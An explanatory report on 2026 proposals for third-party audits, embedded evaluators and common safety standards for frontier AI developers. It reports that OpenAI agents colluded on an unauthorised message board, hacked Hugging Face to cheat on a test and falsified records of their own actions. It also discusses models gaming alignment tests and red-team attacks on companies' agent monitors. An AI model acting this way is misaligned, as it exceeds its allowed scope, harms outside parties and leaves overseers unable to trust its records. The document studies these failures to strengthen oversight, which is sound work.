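# Independent audits and common safety standards for frontier AI companies: the proposals and the objections

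## Why outside checks on AI companies are being demanded

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Laws that apply only to such companies usually identify them by the amount of computation used to train a model, and sometimes by revenue too. For most of their history, these companies have decided for themselves how to look for dangers in their models and what to publish about them. During 2026, the heads of several of the companies, members of Congress and the White House all proposed having outsiders check this work and holding every developer to the same safety standards.

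The basic tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, an evaluation might measure how much a model helps a biology student who wants to make a pathogen, or how often it cheats on a programming task.

If a company tests whether its new model can help with biological weapons and publishes a reassuring score, readers have only the company's word for it. If an outside laboratory runs the same test, readers no longer have to trust the company about the score, but they still know nothing about a stronger model that the company uses only in-house, or about what managers do when a score is bad. A third-party audit is meant to cover these as well. An outside body checks the company's safety claims, practices and models against stated criteria, including whether staff ran tests when they had promised to and whether bad results led to the safeguards the company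 had announced.

An auditor needs criteria, which can come from the company's own safety framework or from common standards. Most large developers have published a safety framework, which explains how the company tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. An auditor can check a company against its own framework, but a company with a lax framework would then pass easily. Common standards set the same safety requirements for all frontier developers, which is why proposals for audits often come with proposals for standards.

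Independent audits and common standards may not be enough, even together. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warned that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wanted agreed ways of measuring, channels for telling outsiders about a failed check, a duty to fix what the testers find, and clarity about who is responsible for what.

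### How the companies came to check themselves

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. Twelve companies had published one by the December 2025 version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks side by side. At least eight of the twenty companies that made the promise had not.

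All twelve companies described safeguards for releasing a model, some form of accountability, and a process for revising the framework, but fewer made the harder commitments. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new protections. Eight gave conditions under which they would halt development. Only seven committed to testing that draws out a model's full abilities. This last commitment matters because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and a company that tests its own models has little reason to be more thorough.

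The thresholds themselves differ in ways that matter to anyone comparing two companies. Here is one threshold for biological, chemical or similar weapons from each of four frameworks, paraphrased from the passages that METR collected:

| Company | The model crosses the line when |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon |
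| OpenAI | it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind | it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft | it gives an expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a moderately skilled person meaningful help with a known one |

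The same test result could cross one of the four lines and fall short of another, even though they look alike, because they are defined for different attackers and only two fix a baseline for comparison. The frameworks also covered different dangers. Meta's dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's added harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. Cohere, a smaller company, focused on risks such as malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

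Outside scrutiny had a modest place in these documents from early on. METR first compared frameworks in August 2024, when it had three to study. In all three, the companies said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards. METR found "accountability" in all twelve of the later frameworks, but that category still covers intentions as well as working arrangements, so the finding doesn't show that all twelve companies have oversight in place.

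Since then some of this has become law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under the California law, though, the developer still decides much of what an auditor could later hold it to, because it writes the framework itself.

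### From a standards body to auditor deadlines

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a policy framework for how governments should handle frontier AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that politics moves too slowly and compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

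Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with an essay titled "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age". He wanted a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. The template was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. The industry would also fund Hassabis's version, which would employ technical experts under US government oversight, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

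In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Amodei called for permanent outside evaluators inside every frontier company and committed Anthropic to accepting them at once. Nolan (2026) covered both events in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

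Rivals responded within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wanted leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were meanwhile discussing an industry standards body. Rubio-Licht traces those talks to Hassabis's July essay, so they were under way before the alarm in September.

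On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists outside evaluators and independent board oversight among its terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but told reporters that it was only "a start".

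In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Congress base a law on five principles: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

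The accord's promises were given deadlines on 3 December, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", in White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to announce a roadmap for technical controls on its models by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. (Reports of the December meeting list SpaceX as the signatory instead of xAI; both are Musk's.) The pledges remain voluntary, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and they set no deadline for completing the audits.

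### Amodei's case and the three steps

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argues more explicitly than the other documents that outsiders should get involved now, and it gives two reasons.

One reason for these demands is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of this, and that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. If he is right, the older practice of testing a model shortly before release becomes less useful, because much of what matters would happen earlier, inside the company, while one model helps to train the next. Amodei therefore wants evaluators to assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

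The other reason is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but the worry is what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do. He thought that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one company head's forecast, and readers may reasonably doubt the dates. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that similar though milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that the fault therefore did not lie with one careless firm.

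Another reason for outside checks is that companies may ignore warnings from their own staff. Basu recounts that on the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, people inside the company had seen trouble coming but lacked the power to make anyone act. Employees elsewhere seem to have similar concerns. In an essay on AI self-improvement, the policy writers Fist and Khan describe an open letter signed by more than 1,300 people at American frontier companies. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

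Amodei also uses the word "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. In Amodei's view, this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful ones go wrong. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, and Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

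The plan for getting there has three steps, which Amodei says need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge whether its models are aligned. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's own staff.
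2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some such agreements difficult, so this step needs government help.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. ABC News sets out Amodei's order of difficulty: a ban on plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons would be the most feasible, shared testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still.

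The later steps depend on the first. A company that slows down while its competitors carry on falls behind, so none of them has much reason to slow down just because a rival promises to. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. Anthropic's own record shows why someone should verify. In November a group found that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Amodei may still be sincere, since the argument is that no company can easily slow down alone, but a chief executive's stated intention to slow down is poor evidence of how fast the company is going.

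Some critics of the proposals argue that costly audits, and standards that the leading companies help to write, would protect those companies from smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has brought accusations of regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Other critics argue that outsiders with the power to declare a model unsafe would eventually use it to stop AI development altogether. Still others think the schemes are too weak to restrain anyone. Basu summarizes part of the White House accord as "police yourselves", and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice that Anthropic presents as an example to the industry "woefully inadequate".

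## What access outside evaluators would get

Anyone with an account can test a released AI model. A researcher can ask it thousands of questions, score the answers and publish the results without the company's permission. Such a test shows how the model behaves with the company's safeguards switched on, but shows little about what it could do without them. If the model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the researcher can't easily tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. The score can also mislead when customers use the model as an agent, connected to other software so that it can carry out tasks. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

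When evaluators test a model before release, the company can still fix faults or hold the model back. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way, and published summaries in June and September 2026. But a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that insiders could misuse such a model, or that it could act against its developer's wishes while doing the company's own work. The main model behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal OpenAI model, which an evaluator who tested only models about to be released could have missed.

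### Reasoning, records and training

Current models usually write out a chain of thought, the text they produce while working toward an answer or action, and companies tend to keep the raw version from customers. Evaluators who can read it learn something about why a model acted as it did. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, for a pilot study that METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

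Evaluators with access to a model's weights, its trained parameters, can also run the model without the company's involvement, retrain it to see what it can do once it stops refusing, and examine its internal activity directly. Solaiman noted that reproducing another evaluator's test may require the weights. An evaluator who uses the company's interface has to trust that the company is providing the model it claims to provide.

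Even complete access to a model doesn't show evaluators what the company knows or has decided, so they also need documents and conversations with staff. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

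The next risk report, in August, showed how much this can matter. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read, where Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Questioning the models would not have uncovered the doubts in the private report.

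Observing training as it happens would also help outside evaluators interpret alignment test scores. Companies publish these scores, but Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. A model that has learned to recognise the tests can get the same score as a well-behaved one. Someone who saw the training material, and what the developers changed after a bad result, would have a better chance of telling the two apart. METR's list of its work up to early November includes no study of a training run observed in this way. The nearest examples are two exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that the companies use to monitor their own agents. The testers found new weaknesses in both exercises.

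### What an embedded evaluator would do

Most outside access so far has been through temporary visits, in which the company and the evaluator agree on some questions and the company gathers the relevant records. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators, who stay at the company and can observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees. An evaluator with this ongoing access can notice problems that nobody thought to ask about.

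Amodei's proposal gives these evaluators several jobs, and they need a different kind of access for each. To verify a safety commitment, they need dated internal records. If a company has promised to test every new model before its engineers start using it, an evaluator can compare the date of the test with the date the engineers got the model. To report incidents, they need to see logs and internal discussions so that they can learn about failures the company has not announced. To assess training pipelines as well as finished models, they need technical staff who can follow how one model helps to produce the next.

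Anthropic says it wants outside evaluators because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes letting outsiders read the sensitive material and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

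The proposal gives less detail about what should happen after an evaluator makes a finding. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. An evaluator who reports a dangerous incident only to the chief executive has a very different role from one who must also report it to a government agency.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

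Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and the comparison fits their daily work. Both learn how an institution runs by being there, and both can see things that would never appear in a published report.

Bank supervisors have much stronger legal powers than private AI evaluators. In the United States, supervisors act for public agencies, and their powers come from statute. Federal banking agencies can require a bank to produce its records, order it to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives, and the bank can't dismiss its examiners. A private evaluator has only the rights that its agreement with the company provides. It can ask for a file, but it has no power of its own to force disclosure or to delay the release of a model it thinks unsafe.

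Four days after Amodei's essay appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges added that if Amodei really believes METR could check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, something has gone badly wrong with the policy. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it is less damaging to the plan, because Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to take the same step, and later included embedded evaluators among the principles for a proposed law.

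Private evaluators may be freer than bank examiners to publish what they find. Bank examiners' reports are generally confidential, whereas METR publishes its assessments. Because METR can't issue orders, its influence comes mostly from publicity, so the company's right to cut passages from a report matters more than it would in banking.

### What Anthropic has done since September

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture,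 which is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace, and they can see about as much in its internal tools as its own risk assessors can. Anthropic also listed SecureBio, which works on biological risks, among its evaluators, and said it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

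METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and Anthropic decides what falls within them. An evaluator who disagrees about a passage therefore has no neutral party to appeal to, at least under the terms EconoTimes describes.

METR's largest piece of work at Anthropic shows what these rights can mean in practice. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's public commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The work led to METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled,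 although METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. The terms printed there let Anthropic redact any non-public information and don't mention fixed categories. They are broader than the terms announced in October, perhaps because the project started earlier. METR did keep the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

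All of this is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it. EconoTimes reports that the company aims to have a proposal for government support of such evaluators ready by 15 December 2026. The proposal would cover who funds them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

Other companies have promised more than they have visibly done. OpenAI said in September that it would match Anthropic, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found both companies expanding their work with outsiders. The clearest published result at OpenAI is the three-week attack on its monitoring system by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They examined one important system closely, but only for a limited time. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot in the spring, and the White House accord also commits them to outside checks, but neither the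 pilot nor a hired auditor is equivalent to a resident team.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's handling of the July incident is the most detailed example of what outsiders can learn during a visit. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate, and their cooperation led to the attack.

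On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. The outsiders' analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

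The main records the investigators received were a copy of the agents' improvised message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing a single agent's actions and raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

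OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators noted in a draft that this left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first batch, from a simpler search for every agent that had used the board. METR then traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra data, but the inquiry initially relied on transcripts selected by the company under investigation, and the investigators received more because that company agreed to supply them.

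From these records, the investigators established facts that nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's side of the attack. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they were looking for ways to cheat. The agents' reasoning suggested that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored and secondarily to steal the answers. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. Some had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts.

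That last finding also weakens the evidence for the others, since investigators depend on the same records. METR saw only small and obvious trials and thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the message board, but could not rule it out. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. Because many of them ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), the investigators had to leave much of the reading to an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents on the board also ran on that model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and METR expects that others remain.

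Other limits came from OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither. They also didn't assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned repairs were adequate. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers, and they had no direct access to the company's infrastructure.

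METR's report is good evidence of what a large group of agents did and thought during one week, but it can't show whether OpenAI has fixed the cause of the trouble. An embedded team might have been better able to judge this, since it could have followed the trouble from May onwards and asked for records as its questions changed.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR's private version for the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so METR paraphrased others. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong called such terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an American plane crash. If companies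 won't grant this, the reader wanted the law to require it for sufficiently severe incidents.

### Trade secrets, theft and friendship

Companies object that outsiders would learn, and might spread, the methods that keep the companies ahead. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in November, saying they removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. The argument has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits, because if the danger is that AI is advancing too fast, publishing methods that speed it up would increase the danger.

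In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), writing as Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that will read it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has the stronger argument about rivals, provided the committee can keep a secret, because a second confidential reader could check METR's judgement without giving competitors any information.

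Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks that evidence about risk should be public. Accountants can check confidential books because they broadly agree on how to do it, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A trusted evaluator's private verdict therefore gives other researchers little to test or improve. This is a strong argument for publishing experiments and measurements, though it doesn't require a company to publish how it trains its models. Some of what Anthropic left out of its public risk report in August was only a less confident statement of its own estimate, which seems unlikely to have helped a rival build anything.

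Giving evaluators access also creates a security risk, because every additional person or organisation with access is another possible way in for attackers. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards. Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to public models and used it heavily. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

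Those incidents are a reason not to send weights to an evaluator's own computers. They are a much weaker objection to embedding, because an embedded evaluator can work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's team does at Anthropic, and the sensitive material can stay where it is. But the evaluator then depends on tools that the company controls.

Evaluators who share an office with the company they are assessing may also come to adopt its point of view. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. METR has also acknowledged another pressure. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, the investigators wrote that their work depends on good relationships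 with companies, and that they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this affected decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions.

METR's defenders can point out that it takes no payment from the companies for these assessments, told readers how much Anthropic had redacted, and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. Familiarity is also useful, because few people outside this small community could follow a training run well enough to question it. But METR had agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low, so its disagreement didn't require the company to delay a model or give up revenue. A finding that did would be a harder test of METR's independence.

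## What an audit can establish about a model and its developer

An audit needs both access and a claim that could turn out to be false. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders might check such claims at a frontier AI company. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had more than forty co-authors, including some from METR and other organisations that might do the checking.

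### From a claim to a report

Suppose a company says that its safeguards stop customers from using a model to break into computer networks. Before checking this claim, an auditor has to agree with the company on which version of the model it covers, whether it includes business customers who may switch off some filters, and whether a partial answer counts as help. Otherwise, almost any result could fit the claim.

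The auditor then needs criteria for what counts as enough evidence. These can come from regulations, technical standards, industry practice or the company's own promises. Brundage and colleagues concede that no sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI are generally accepted, so auditors must partly write their own. They recommend borrowing the scientific practice of registering the questions, measures and pass marks before any results come in. An auditor who has declared that two successful break-ins in 500 attempts mean failure can't then loosen that standard after seeing the results.

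In this example, the evidence would include the company's test results, filter settings and incident records, and interviews with the people who run the safeguards. The auditor also needs proof that the model under test is the one customers are using. A company can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, for instance by giving it a new tool or loosening a filter.

To test the claim, the auditor can rerun a sample of the company's tests to check the reported scores, and attack the safeguards in ways the company didn't choose. The auditor's questions have to stay secret, since a model trained on a test's questions will tend to pass it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these questions without consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text in their test sets so that they can later detect whether a model was trained on them.

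After that, the auditor has to judge what the results mean. The company should get a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and readers should be able to see what it disputed. If the company has refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

The final report gives the scope, the auditor's level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning. It should also state the conditions under which the conclusions hold. A finding about a model with one set of filters no longer applies once the company changes them, which could happen within days.

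### Rules, controls and safety

An auditor might check whether a company followed its own rules, whether its controls work, or whether its model is acceptably safe. Each is harder to establish than the one before, and the public may credit a company with passing the third check when it has passed only the first.

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules largely from dated records, such as a test result or a named executive's approval. This is difficult mainly when the rules are loose. xAI's statement that it "may utilize" certain procedures gives an auditor almost nothing to check, because the company would be consistent with it whether or not it used them.

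Controls are harder to check because they have to work against an opponent. An auditor who gets past a filter has shown that it can fail, but three weeks of unsuccessful attempts show only that this team, using these methods, couldn't get past it in that time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body for safety practices, treats testing controls as separate from measuring what a model can do. It says companies first assess a model's capabilities and then their mitigations, and that outsiders can help with both.

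To judge whether a model is acceptably safe, an auditor needs to know whether its controls work, what the model could do if they failed, who would try to exploit it, and how much more damage those people could do with the model than without it. An auditor can estimate the probability of a disaster, but someone must then decide how much risk the public should bear, because no test can show that.

An audit's findings can also be mixed. In its August review of Anthropic, METR found that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the company had crossed its own early-warning threshold. A newspaper could have reported that as a pass or a failure, depending on which finding it considered the point of the audit.

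Some critics want auditors to assess a developer's safety rules as well as its compliance with them. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay about New York's law on frontier AI, proposes that auditors check compliance and test safeguards by attacking them. Auditors would also repeat the developer's capability tests, in case the developer had selected favourable results, and judge whether its safety framework is designed to manage the risks it is meant to address.

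Even a correct audit finding can mislead if people treat a finding about one part of a company as if it described the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, a company may have a well-behaved public model and a riskier one that only employees use. It may also protect its customer interface carefully but leave the servers that store its models exposed to thieves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

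A 2021 New York City law required audits of AI hiring tools, but it appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. The advocacy group warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An audit of the wrong thing is arguably worse than no audit, because the company can advertise that it passed.

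### The four risks in Anthropic's proposal

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would have outside evaluators assess four risks. Anthropic chose these risks because it considers their potential harm severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

Evaluators can test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks fairly directly, by giving it an isolated network with known weaknesses and seeing how far it gets. They can't run the equivalent experiment for biological weapons, so they have to use substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory problems, or harmless tasks that some volunteers attempt with the model's help and others without it.

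Loss of control means a model acts against its developer's wishes and people can't reliably stop it. To assess this risk, an evaluator has to study what the model tends to do as well as what it can do, for example by giving it a task it can finish only by cheating. The last risk, automated research and development, is that AI will speed up research in ways that make the other three risks worse. The main example is AI systems that build better AI systems.

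Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look beyond these four risks to ordinary errors that harm users, the theft of user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm. Anthropic's narrower scope makes auditing more manageable, but a model could pass an audit of all four risks and still harm many of its users.

Anthropic's proposal is demanding within its scope. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, question the company and examine its most capable models. It would then publish a review of the company's reasoning and redactions, including any disagreement about the level of risk in each area. This requires a judgement about safety, which is the hardest of the three jobs. Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist.

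In the June essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compared AI models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before they may fly commercially. But aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of knowledge about why planes crash. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says that for AI there is "little agreement around key risks and how they might arise". An AI evaluator has to work out what the dangerous failures would look like while testing for them.

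### Testing for automated AI research

METR's tests of automated AI research show what an evaluator does in one of these areas. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also attempted, and measures each task's difficulty by how long those people needed. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon among public models was up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

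A computer can check the answers to the programming tasks, but it can't check much of research this way. METR therefore also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator who had used only the programming tasks would have overestimated how much research the models could take over.

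These scores describe models, but Anthropic's safety framework sets its threshold for the company as a whole. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for crossing it. The company's AI capabilities must be improving, or look set to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI doing the research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

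This criterion is unusually precise, but METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace doesn't settle whether the company has met it. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3, with the threshold of two near the middle, and METR measured it against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

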